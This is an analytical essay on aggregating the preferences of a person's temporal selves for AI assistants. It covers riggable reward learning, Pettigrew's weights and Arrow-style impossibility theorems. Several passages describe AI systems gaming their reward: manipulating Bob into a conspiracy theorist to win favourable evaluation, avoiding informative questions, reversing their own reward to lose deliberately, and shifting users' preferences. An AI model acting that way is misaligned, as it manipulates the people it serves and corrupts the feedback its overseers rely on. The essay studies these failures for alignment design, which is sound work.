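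A riggable process can lead to an outcome that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking their mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get by asking their father. Yet asking their father would score higher under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process can be made to lead to it by suitably relabelling the reward functions.

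Final reward has the same defect. In the altered version of Bob's case, where both Bobs prefer constant inaction, an AI optimising final reward exposes him at the last step so that influenced Bob will be the one who evaluates it.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid containing money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Collecting the money was worth 10 to a banker, collecting the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracted 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked either parent treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It collected the money instead and received half of the 10 points, for a total of 4.9 after the turn penalty. Under the doctor's reward function, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. An assistant trained to satisfy someone's considered views might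 similarly learn not to prompt that person to reflect.

A fixed weighted average of the selves' reward functions is unriggable because it is the same after every history. Initial reward is also unriggable, but it gives one self all the weight. So unriggability, which prevents the AI from choosing the reward function it is judged by, doesn't show that the designer chose the weights fairly.

The condition is also weaker than it sounds. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, it has a one-half chance of ending up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

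To exclude this, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that it can't alter. A fixed average also meets this condition if the designer settles the scores and weights in advance. However, Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Letting Bob adjust the weights later gives the AI a reason to influence his changes, but preventing him from doing so makes any mistake in the weights permanent.

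An AI that gains nothing from changing its judge may still change the person. If exposure has the higher weighted sum, the AI exposes Bob and he becomes a conspiracy theorist. It would expose him just as readily if this had no effect on him. Carroll and colleagues point out that even an AI rewarded only for behaving randomly could change people's preferences as a side effect. They add that earlier researchers often assumed such side effects were less harmful than influence the AI has a direct incentive to exert, but that simulated recommender systems give reason to doubt this.

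### Averaging the two Bobs

The table adds up the two Bobs' three-step totals in different ways, with natural Bob's first. (Dividing by the number of selves to get an average wouldn't change any of the rankings.)

| How the designer counts | Never expose | Always expose | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, original scores | 30 − 300 = −270 | −300 + 300 = 0 | Always expose |
| Equal weights, each Bob's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |
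| Natural Bob listed as two states, original scores | 30 + 30 − 300 = −240 | −300 − 300 + 300 = −300 | Never expose |

In the first row, influenced Bob wins because his preferences are stronger on the scale used. Each exposure adds 200 to his total and takes only 110 from natural Bob's. Rescaling removes this advantage, and every policy then ties, including those that expose Bob once or twice. With the original scores, natural Bob would need just under 65 per cent of the weight for inaction to win.

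A designer could easily end up with the third row, because a cognitive state includes moods, and cheerful natural Bob and gloomy natural Bob could be listed separately. Merging states that have identical reward functions would be sensible, but it wouldn't help if gloomy Bob scored inaction at 9 instead of 10, since his reward function would then differ from cheerful Bob's.

Another remedy is to weight each state by how long Bob spends in it, so that splitting a state also splits its weight. But the AI affects how long he spends in each state. Under constant inaction, natural Bob has all the weight, and the average is 30. Under constant exposure, he has a third of the weight and influenced Bob has two thirds, so the average is 100 and the AI exposes him. This weighting prevents manipulation by splitting states but allows manipulation by changing how long Bob spends in them. The designer could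 avoid both by using the time Bob would have spent in each state if the AI had done nothing, but then natural Bob gets all the weight, as under natural-shifts reward.

A result that depends on a choice isn't necessarily biased. A designer could have a good reason to choose a particular scale or list, and could do so before knowing which Bob would benefit. Whether the result is biased depends on whether such reasons exist.

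### Comparing strengths of preference

To use the original scores, the designer has to assume that influenced Bob's 200 points represent a stronger preference than natural Bob's 110, an assumption called intertemporal comparability. A fixed average needs only a common unit, but the designer can't get one from either Bob's choices, which show only how he ranks his own options. Carroll and colleagues credit Harsanyi with the first detailed study by an economist of welfare under changing tastes, in 1953. His approach already assumed that a person's judgements before and after a change were comparable.

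The rescaling in the table is an example of what Pettigrew calls the Zero-One Rule, one of several methods he considers. The rule scores each self's best option at 1 and worst at 0, so no self can gain by exaggerating. If influenced Bob scored exposure at a million, his best option would still count as 1. But the rule treats every self's stakes as equal, so a self who barely cares has as much say as one who is desperate.

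It also makes the result depend on options that the AI will never choose. Suppose the AI could, at each step, lock Bob out of all his accounts. Natural Bob scores this at −1,090 and influenced Bob at −100, the same as inaction. Natural Bob's scale now runs from −1,090 to 10, so exposure rises from 0 to 0.9 on it:

| Rescaled score for one step | Do nothing | Expose | Lock out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
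| Influenced Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

Inaction and exposure used to tie, and now exposure wins easily. Neither Bob has changed his mind about either of them.

A more promising method is to look for something that matters equally to both selves and use it as a unit. Perhaps an hour of toothache is equally bad for both Bobs, since believing in conspiracy theories doesn't change how much a toothache hurts. If natural Bob would put up with two hours of toothache to avoid one exposure, and influenced Bob would put up with only one hour to get it, natural Bob's preference is twice as strong and the average favours inaction. This seems a reasonable way to compare the Bobs, but it would be less reliable for someone recovering from depression, who may come to care more about everything, including toothache. In every case, somebody has to judge whether the unit matters equally to both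 selves.

Harsanyi's own approach began a tradition that relies on extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person, with that person's tastes, in a particular situation. For example, someone might prefer being natural Bob with an ordinary feed to being influenced Bob with a feed full of conspiracy theories. If everyone had the same extended preferences, these would provide a common scale.

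People's extended preferences may differ, though, so they need to be aggregated too. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) show that this leads to a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of collective choice. They consider three responses and recommend giving up one of Arrow's conditions, the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two. The Zero-One Rule violates this condition in the example with the locked accounts.

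Greaves and Lederman's problem arises within one life if natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about which of them it is better to be. The designer would then need a rule for combining the two Bobs' extended preferences before combining their ordinary ones. Greaves and Lederman's recommendation may provide such a rule, so comparisons between selves are not hopeless. But the comparison between the two Bobs could then depend on what they think of being some third person, and the designer would have to decide which third people to include.

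### Which selves count

A fixed average needs a fixed list of selves. The list could include every reachable self, but it would then depend on what the AI can do, as it does under ParetoUD. Suppose an update let the AI turn Bob into any of ten kinds of conspiracy theorist, each with a slightly different reward function but all in favour of exposure. With rescaled scores and equal weights, inaction would now get about 1 point and exposure about 10. The two tied before the update, but constant exposure would now be the best policy, even if the developers never intended to produce any of these people.

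Weighting the selves by how likely they are to exist would reduce the influence of unlikely ones. But their likelihood depends on the AI's policy, so the designer would have to calculate it under some baseline policy, and the choice of baseline would partly determine whose preferences prevailed.

Another option is to count only the selves who actually exist. This seems to be Pettigrew's own view, since he says that if he adopted a child and his values changed, he would be a collective of at least two selves, one from before the adoption and one from after. Which selves belong to the collective therefore depends on what he chooses. This is natural enough for a person making a decision, but it means an AI using the same formula could affect which selves count.

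With the original scores and equal weights for each Bob who exists, the AI still leaves Bob alone, because inaction scores 30 and constant exposure averages (−300 + 300)/2 = 0. In the altered case, where both Bobs prefer constant inaction, exposing Bob once and then stopping scores −80 for natural Bob and 302 for influenced Bob. The average is 111, above the 30 for inaction, so the AI overrules both of them. Unlike the fixed average, an average over actual selves is therefore riggable and can go against a unanimous preference.

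Bykvist's view, from *Prudence for Changing Selves*, also counts only what people think of the lives they actually lead. In his marriage example, suppose the married self would score marriage at 4 and single life at 6, while the single self would score marriage at 9 and single life at 5. On a natural way of applying Bykvist's view, the person should stay single, because the single self's score for single life (5) is higher than the married self's score for marriage (4). An average with fixed, equal weights counts all four scores and recommends marriage, which totals 13 against 11 for single life.

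An advantage of Bykvist's approach is that it counts disappointment only if somebody will feel it. The single self's 9 for marriage may just be a fantasy about a life they don't know. But the person may have chosen single life partly because they knew what marriage would be like. A self who hasn't undergone a change is sometimes the only one who can see what is wrong with it, which is the usual reason for listening to natural Bob.

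The list of reachable selves leaves out any self from before the AI arrived, unless the person could return to that state. Pettigrew would give a past self weight if the present one owed it something. An assistant following him would need to know what Alice gave up before she started using it, and whether she still benefits from having done so. Her present reward function doesn't contain those facts about her history.

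### Selves that exist only because of the choice

If an AI can create a new self, the designer has to decide whether that self's satisfaction is a reason to create it. Philosophers ask a similar question about creating new people. On a total view, adding a satisfied person makes the outcome better, while on an average view it does so only if it raises average satisfaction.

Parfit's addiction case, in *Reasons and Persons*, tests the total view within one life. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a plentiful supply. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become painful if you had to wait more than an hour. If a life goes better the more strong desires it satisfies, the injection would improve your life enormously,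 but most people would refuse it.

To compare the ways of scoring in a case like this, suppose your original self doesn't care either way and gives both lives 30. Your addicted self would slightly prefer a life without the drug.

| Addicted self's scores (without the drug, with it) | Total over selves who exist | Average over selves who exist | Total over a fixed list of both selves |
|---|---|---|---|
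| 25, 20 | 30 without, 50 with: inject | 30 without, 25 with: don't inject | 55 without, 50 with: don't inject |
| 45, 40 | 30 without, 70 with: inject | 30 without, 35 with: inject | 75 without, 70 with: don't inject |

The total over existing selves recommends the injection in both rows, simply because the injection adds another set of positive scores. The average recommends it only in the second row, where the addicted self gives higher scores to everything. No self prefers the injection in either row, but only the fixed list avoids recommending it in both.

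The average can also penalize creating a new self too heavily. Suppose the original self again gives 30 to both staying the same and changing, and the new self would give 20 to staying the same and 25 to changing. Neither self objects to the change and the new self prefers it, but changing lowers the average over existing selves from 30 to 27.5.

The fixed list does best in these examples because it has each self evaluate both lives as a whole. Parfit similarly suggested that we should look to people's preferences about their whole lives, or large parts of them, instead of adding up their satisfied desires. For example, an addict who wants every dose may still wish they had never started.

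This doesn't help with Bob, because influenced Bob does endorse the whole course of exposure. If the addicted self gave 10 to a life without the drug and 40 to a life with it, the fixed list would recommend the injection too, by 70 to 40. The AI would then create an addict to satisfy the preferences of someone who would otherwise never have existed. A designer who thinks only existing people have claims will find this absurd. But leaving possible selves out until they exist brings back the two methods that depend on who exists, and both can recommend a change that no self prefers.

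### Objections to Pettigrew's weights

Burri objects that Pettigrew's solution gives little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to one. Her example is Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. In the published version of Pettigrew's book, his retired self would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, and the idea that closer selves deserve more weight supports this. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits and knows she will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to spending the money on portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's retired self, whose values are morally better.

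Pettigrew could accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. Burri recognises that, and objects partly because a theory that allows either answer doesn't help Fernanda choose. She still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Her example also matters to a designer, because if the quality of a self's values can affect its weight, the weights can favour natural Bob without favouring earlier selves in general, but only because the designer has judged his values to be better.

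The philosopher L. A. Paul also objects that people can't know how they will value an experience unlike any they have had before, such as becoming a parent, so they can't put their future selves' utilities into the formula. Pettigrew replies that they can treat those utilities like any other uncertain fact and assign probabilities to them, for instance by looking at what happened to other people. Paul answers that relying on statistics about others to make such a personal choice would be inauthentic. An AI might make these predictions from the records of many users, but that makes Paul's worry more pressing, since the person wouldn't even be doing the calculation.

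Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, but they question whether a person's weights can be separated from their utilities. When natural Bob scores exposure at −100, he may already have considered how happy he would be as a conspiracy theorist and decided it doesn't matter much. Adding influenced Bob's scores would then count that happiness twice. Pettigrew distinguishes between local utilities, which represent what someone values at one time, and global utilities, which also take their other selves into account and should guide their decisions. Averaging local utilities avoids the double counting, but a designer who asks Bob to rate every possible step can't easily tell which kind he is reporting.

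They also warn that even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans if someone reassesses them at every decision. This happens in Bob's case if the weights depend on closeness to the present self, so that the present Bob always gets 70 per cent and the other gets 30 per cent. While Bob is in his natural state, each exposure changes the weighted sum by 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 110 = −17, so the AI plans never to expose him. If a friend then converts him, each exposure changes it by 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 110 = +107. The AI drops its plan and starts exposing him at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist. Fixing the weights at the start would make the plan consistent, but whichever Bob was present when the designer fixed them would keep his 70 per cent permanently.

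## What the impossibility theorems prove about temporal selves

Every objective and every way of averaging considered so far has a drawback, but Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have proved that no neutral objective can exist. They describe their examples as "proofs of existence of failure cases" for the eight objectives they compare, and they count excessive caution as a failure. Their comparison would not be evidence against a ninth objective.

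No single example rules out all eight objectives, either. Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies for five examples, and in each they mark at least one objective's policy as acceptable or roughly acceptable. Constrained real-time reward passes in all five, but only because its policy is to do nothing, which would make a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot pointless. How serious that is depends on how much help a system ought to give, which no proof can settle.

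They conclude that a straightforward solution "may not exist", which is suitably modest. They are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could still make acceptable trade-offs, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

Ruling out every possible objective would require listing conditions that any acceptable objective must meet, then proving that no objective meets them all. Several theorems in social choice theory have this form, but they are about groups of people, so their relevance here depends on whether their conditions are reasonable for the selves within one life.

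### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best known of these theorems in 1950. It concerns rules that take each member's ranking of some options and produce a ranking for the group. Pettigrew restates it for temporal selves. If there are at least three options and a finite number of selves, no rule meets all of the following conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of rankings the selves might have (unrestricted domain).
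2. It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
3. If every self strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (weak Pareto).
4. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. No self is a dictator, whose strict preference always prevails whatever the others prefer.

(Pettigrew's draft defines a dictator as a self whose ranking the collective always copies exactly, ties included. The theorem fails on that definition, because a rule could follow one self and consult another only to break ties. Such a rule meets the other conditions without always copying either self.)

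Majority voting shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose an assistant can organise a woman's evenings around study, exercise or friends, and she ranks these differently at three ages:

| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Study | Exercise | Friends |
| 45 | Exercise | Friends | Study |
| 65 | Friends | Study | Exercise |

Two of the three selves prefer study to exercise, two prefer exercise to friends, and two prefer friends to study. Whatever the assistant chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that forbids cycles.

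A rule with a dictator, in Arrow's sense, privileges one self in the strongest possible way. Arrow's theorem proves only that a rule meeting all his other conditions must have a dictator. A designer who drops the independence condition can use the Borda count, which awards points according to each option's place in each ranking. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, study, exercise and friends each get six points from the woman's three selves, and the assistant could break the tie with a coin toss. This rule treats every self alike and has no dictator, so Arrow's theorem can't show that every rule favours one self.

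The objectives from earlier sections avoid the theorem in different ways. Initial reward has a dictator. Real-time and final reward use the sizes of scores as well as rankings, and can overrule a unanimous preference. ParetoUD doesn't produce a complete ranking, since it accepts several policies without choosing between them. However, a designer gains only so much by giving up a full ranking. Allan Gibbard proved that if strict preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, a rule that meets the other conditions must give a veto to each member of some group, which can include everyone. ParetoUD resembles such a rule because it gives every reachable self a veto.

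### Rankings and strengths of preference

Pettigrew finds it plausible that no self should be a dictator. If one of Aneri's selves always decided, she couldn't weigh her present values against those she would acquire in the police. He thinks we should reject independence instead, and gives the example of two people who are each choosing between five careers. Each has a present self and two equally likely future selves. Both present selves prefer police work to being a librarian, and all the possible future selves prefer the reverse. Independence therefore requires a rule to rank these two careers the same way for both people.

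The Borda count does not favour one temporal self. In the table, each self's favourite career gets five points and its least favourite gets one. The last row shows the average of the points from the present self and from whichever future self comes about, weighted by the chance of each future self.

| | First person: police | First person: librarian | Second person: police | Second person: librarian |
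|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| One possible future self | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| The other possible future self | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected average | 4.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

The first person should become a librarian and the second a police officer. The second person's present self ranks three careers between police work and library work, which suggests a strong preference. The first person's present self ranks none between them. A rule that satisfies Independence must ignore this evidence.

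The evidence is rough, as Pettigrew admits, because someone might value all five careers almost equally and still rank police work first and library work last. He therefore thinks a rule should use strengths of preference directly where they are available. Arrow's framework leaves them out. That was natural for elections, where ballots usually record only rankings, but the selves in a DR-MDP assign numbers to everything the AI does.

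Numerical utilities alone don't avoid Arrow's theorem, though. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that its conclusion still holds if each member has a utility scale but nobody can compare one member's scale with another's. Suppose a designer knows that natural Bob scores inaction 110 points above exposure and that influenced Bob scores exposure 200 points above inaction. If the two scales can't be compared, each can be rescaled separately so that both gaps equal 1. The designer could instead measure each gap against how that Bob scores a third option, but independence forbids this. That leaves only the two Bobs' rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

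Comparing the selves' totals avoids Arrow's impossibility result. With a common unit, a designer can add up the totals, and with a common scale of levels, the designer can maximise the total of whichever self does worst. Neither rule has a dictator. Anyone who cites Arrow's theorem against every objective is therefore assuming that intertemporal comparisons are impossible. The attempts to find a common unit for the two Bobs showed that the grounds for such comparisons are open to dispute, but Arrow's theorem doesn't help settle that dispute.

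### How much one person's selves can disagree

Other writers have applied the theorem within a single person. In the 1980s, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause treated a person's different points of view as the members of a group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies the theorem to the influences that shape someone, such as family and friends. On this account, people either behave like fanatics devoted to one influence, which corresponds to Arrow's dictatorship, or reach some compromise. The paper treats the theorem mainly as a constraint that helps its model match familiar features of human thought, such as choosing differently when the same options are described differently. In both applications, the members exist in one person at the same time, not one after another.

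The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to this use of the theorem. Arrow's proof compares different rankings of the same options, which makes sense for voters because they might have ranked the same candidates differently. But it is hard to see how the same acts could have ranked differently by a value such as kindness, because how kind an act is depends on what the act is like. Her argument is weaker against temporal selves, since Bob at forty, like a voter, could have ranked the same news feeds differently.

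A better reason to doubt the unrestricted domain is that people often change gradually. In the example of the woman's evenings, the cycle arises because she changes her mind and then changes it back. She prefers study to exercise at 25, exercise to study at 45, and study to exercise again at 65. If someone changes their mind at most once about each pair of options, majority voting produces no cycles. With an odd number of selves and no ties in their rankings, it always reproduces the ranking of the middle self. To see why, suppose the middle self prefers study to exercise. Any change of mind about these two comes either before or after the middle self, so all the selves on the other side agree with the middle self, and together they form a majority.

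For people who change in this way, the middle self is therefore a dictator, even though majority voting counts every self once and ignores their dates. It's hard to call this favouritism, since the middle self prevails because its preferences lie between those of the earlier and later selves. But the designer influences which self is in the middle by deciding how to divide up the life.

A designer can't rely on preferences changing gradually, because the same rule may have to serve millions of people, including some who return to old preferences, and the system itself may be able to push someone back and forth. For the same reason, a designer has to consider what the rule would do with rankings a given person never holds, even though someone reflecting only on their own life could ignore them. This is the best reply to the objection that those other rankings are irrelevant because each person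 has only one actual history.

Arrow's theorem also has versions for a single history, which economists developed in the 1970s. They replace the unrestricted domain with the assumption that the selves disagree in enough different ways about a varied enough set of options. They also need a stronger condition in place of independence, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the selves' rankings of them have the same pattern. A designer who would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana to exercise has rejected that condition, because the two cases differ only in what the options are.

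### When the selves hold different beliefs

The weak Pareto condition seems the hardest of Arrow's conditions to reject, but temporal selves may all agree only because some of them are mistaken. Suppose Alice's assistant could enrol her in a cookery class. Earlier Alice wants to learn healthy cooking, Later Alice wants to learn rich cooking, and each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the class teaches the kind she wants. Each would score the class at 9 if it does and at −11 if it does not, and would score staying at home at 0.

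Each Alice expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−11) = 5 from the class, so both want to enrol. But whichever kind of cooking it teaches, one Alice scores the class at 9 and the other at −11, for an average of −1. An assistant that gave their values equal weight would therefore keep her out of the class against both their wishes, whichever kind of cooking it believed the class taught.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this conflict is general. Under some further conditions, a rule that combines members' beliefs separately from their values can't always respect unanimous preferences unless it has a dictator. Philippe Mongin later found a similar conflict without requiring beliefs and values to be combined separately. It arises when members' beliefs and values are diverse enough and the group must itself maximise expected utility. The two Alices agree on the action for incompatible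 reasons, and Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity".

These theorems assume that the collective must respect preferences that depend on each member's own beliefs. A DR-MDP instead has one transition function, which supplies the probabilities for every self's expected total. If the assistant thinks healthy and rich cooking are equally likely, the class has an expected score of −1 for each Alice, so both would rather stay at home and the conflict disappears.

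*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* suggests the same remedy for Harsanyi's theorem, which also assumes agreed probabilities. The designer would give every member "ideal" preferences that use a single set of probabilities, such as the assistant's. Carroll and colleagues also mention an objective that scores each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI couldn't gain by deceiving them. They regard the decision to separate beliefs from preferences as a value judgement, and separating them using people's feedback is also hard.

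The two Alices have conflicting beliefs about the class, and a better-informed assistant can correct both, so overriding them doesn't favour either one. But it gives the assistant's beliefs authority over Alice's, which is a serious matter if the assistant may be wrong or if the disagreement isn't about checkable facts.

### When the selves discount the future differently

*Consistent Aggregation* proves an impossibility theorem about differences in patience. A discount factor, $\gamma$, is the present value of one unit of reward that arrives a step later, so a lower $\gamma$ means less patience. The paper's example is someone with two competing objectives. Each step of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and each step of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Adding the values of each plan under the two objectives gives these totals:

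| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays again. They never start work, which is the worst plan in the table.

Theorem 4 in the paper shows that no choice of weights would solve the problem in general. It assumes that every member and the collective rank plans by expected utility and are dynamically consistent, meaning that they rank tomorrow's plans the same way today as they will tomorrow. If every member is indifferent between two plans, the collective must be too. The rule for combining members' preferences must accept any preferences, including different discount factors, and let each member affect the result. If there are at least three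 policies, none a mixture of the other two, no rule meets all these conditions.

The reason is fairly simple. By Harsanyi's theorem, the collective value is a weighted sum of the members' values. Consider two plans that begin with the same action, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences in value that two members will see between them tomorrow. Today, each member discounts that difference by its own factor. For the collective to rank the plans the same way on both days, it must have a discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ for which

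$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$$

This must hold for every pair of plans, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ can vary independently. If neither weight is zero, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ must both equal $\gamma_\Sigma$, so the members can't differ in patience.

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, describes a related result by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv. If people with different discount factors evaluate the same stream of consumption, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. Without a dictator, it is biased towards the present. For example, suppose a group averages the discounted values of two members whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. It would take 10 now over 13 at the next step, because it values the 13 at 9.1.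 If both rewards were ten steps later, it would value them at about 1.7 and 2.0 and prefer to wait for the 13.

### Does this affect temporal selves?

The theorem in *Consistent Aggregation* applies only when members differ in patience, meaning that they have different discount factors. In the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, each self adds up its scores over the horizon without discounting, so every discount factor is 1. The two Bobs disagree about what is good rather than about how much to discount the future, so a fixed average of their scores gives a consistent plan.

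Differences in patience could still matter in real life. A twenty-year-old may care much less than a fifty-year-old about what happens in thirty years. The theorem would apply if both selves judged the whole future and the designer wanted a plan that never needed revising.

Even then, a designer can avoid the impossibility by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. Under Theorem 5 in the paper, the designer multiplies each member's weight by its discount factor after every step. In the example, work and play both start with a weight of 1, which falls to 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play after one step of play. Starting work now has a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more step first has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

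Alcalá obtains consistent collective preferences the same way in a model of a group's saving and consumption, rescaling the weights at each step so that they add up to 1. If two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 start with equal weights, the more patient one has 64 per cent of the weight after one step and 99.7 per cent after ten. Neither is a dictator, but the less patient one soon has almost no influence.

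He also draws on Yoram Halevy's distinction between three properties of preferences. Preferences are stationary if delaying two rewards by the same amount doesn't change how someone ranks them. They are time-invariant if the ranking depends only on how far off the rewards are, not on the date of the judgement. They are time-consistent if the ranking of two rewards on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third, so a rule can be time-consistent without being stationary if it isn't time-invariant. The preferences of someone whose values change aren't time-invariant, so there is little reason to require time invariance of a rule that combines the preferences of their temporal selves.

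Consistency also has a drawback. According to *Consistent Aggregation*, it implies, when combined with some mild conditions, that preferences in the first period decide everything afterwards. Those preferences could belong to an impartial third party who has already combined the views of every self, so the result doesn't prove that the first self must be a dictator. The first-period preferences favour the first self only if the designer uses that self's preferences alone.

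The paper proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 controls how much authority earlier preferences keep. It tests this on a version of the example in which the person gradually comes to value only occasional play, once every ten steps:

| $\eta$ | What the person does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
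| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

When $\eta$ is 0.9, the first self gets 97 per cent of the value it could have had, and the later selves still get their occasional play. The designer has to choose $\eta$, but intermediate values give neither the first self nor the later ones complete control.

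For people who can't commit themselves to a plan, economists have another response, intrapersonal equilibrium, in which a person correctly predicts what their future selves will do and acts accordingly. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) reviews this work. Such predictions don't help the person choosing between work and play if today's choice has no effect on later ones, because playing now adds 0.5 and working adds only 0.3, whatever they expect to do later. An AI assistant that could commit them to a plan would help, but it would also give today's self power over later selves, which is what makes initial reward worrying.

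*Monotone additive statistics* avoids the conflict by dropping the requirement that the collective maximise expected utility. When a reward will arrive at an uncertain time, each member's certainty equivalent is the definite delay they consider equally good. Suppose a reward will arrive either immediately or in ten years, with equal probability. The certainty equivalent is about 3.8 years for someone with a continuous discount rate of 0.1 a year, and about 1.4 years for someone with a rate of 0.5. With equal weights, the collective's certainty equivalent is the average of the two, about 2.6 years.

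The paper proves that averages of this kind are the only rules in its framework that are stationary and respect unanimous preferences. If the collective must also maximise expected utility, the only rules left are dictatorships. The paper therefore attributes the impossibility to the expected utility requirement. But the collective's members all value the rewards in the same way and differ only in patience, so the rule might help a person who becomes more patient with age, but it couldn't settle whether Bob should see conspiracy theories.

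### When the selves exaggerate

Even a fair rule can fail if the selves misreport their preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that under real-time reward, natural Bob and influenced Bob could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other. Over three steps, constant exposure totals 100 and inaction totals 30. If natural Bob lowers his score for exposure from −100 to −171, constant exposure totals 29, and the AI leaves him alone. But influenced Bob can then raise his score for exposure to 101, bringing the total to 31. Natural Bob can respond with −173, and so on without end.

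A limit on the scores would stop this. Suppose scores must lie between −100 and 100, and both Bobs exaggerate as much as they can. Natural Bob scores inaction at 100 and exposure at −100, and influenced Bob does the opposite. Constant inaction totals 300 and constant exposure totals 100, so natural Bob wins. If Bob starts out influenced, constant exposure totals 300, and influenced Bob wins. The same holds over any horizon. So with a limit and full exaggeration, real-time reward preserves whichever Bob is there at the start, just as initial reward does. Averaging the two Bobs' scores with fixed, equal weights would make every policy tie.

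Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voting rules in general have this weakness. If a rule selects one of at least three possible outcomes without using chance, and members may have any preferences, either the rule has a dictator or some member can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers rules that use scores instead of rankings. The theorem explains why a cleverer scoring rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely, though the contest between the two Bobs doesn't prove the theorem.

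One way out is for the designer to pick one of the selves at random, with equal chances, and follow its preferences. No self could then gain by misreporting, because its report would matter only if it were picked, and the designer would then act on it. In Bob's case, this would give natural Bob an expected total of (30 − 300)/2 = −135 and influenced Bob (−300 + 300)/2 = 0. The lottery doesn't favour either Bob in advance, though many people would dislike a system that decided by chance whether to turn someone into a conspiracy theorist.

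Pettigrew thinks tactical voting isn't a problem for a person choosing on behalf of their own selves, because the person combines the selves' real preferences, not their reported ones. A designer lacks that advantage, because a system that learns from feedback can learn only from what people say or do. Someone who knows the system will keep today's ratings has a reason to slant them. But the earlier self has to give its ratings before it can see the later self's, so a real contest would be more limited than the one between the Bobs.

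Pettigrew also considers a self that changes its preferences instead of misreporting them. In his careers example, the first person's present self only slightly prefers police work, and the Borda count ranks becoming a librarian first. If that self could train itself to hate the idea of being a librarian, the Borda count would rank police work first. He doubts that people can change their own preferences this way. An AI assistant might be better at changing people's preferences, and could do so for its own purposes, so a rule that relies on honest answers also needs protection against the assistant that collects them.

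The table sets out the theorems with the conditions that matter most for their use within one life.

| Theorem | Key conditions | Do they hold within one life? | What follows for the claim that every objective favours one self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Any combination of rankings, a complete ranking without cycles, respect for unanimity, independence | Independence is doubtful, and some people change too gradually to produce cycles | There must be a dictator only if the designer keeps all the other conditions |
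| Sen's extension of Arrow | The same, with strengths of preference that nobody can compare between selves | Only if intertemporal comparisons are impossible | With comparable strengths, a designer can add up totals without a dictator |
| Arrow for a single history | Varied disagreements, and the same verdict wherever the pattern of rankings is the same | Not if the content of the options matters, as with Bob and Diana | A designer who looks at content avoids the theorem |
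| Hylland and Zeckhauser; Mongin | Different beliefs and values, and respect for unanimity based on each self's own beliefs | Not if one set of probabilities applies to every self | A designer can correct mistaken beliefs without favouring a self |
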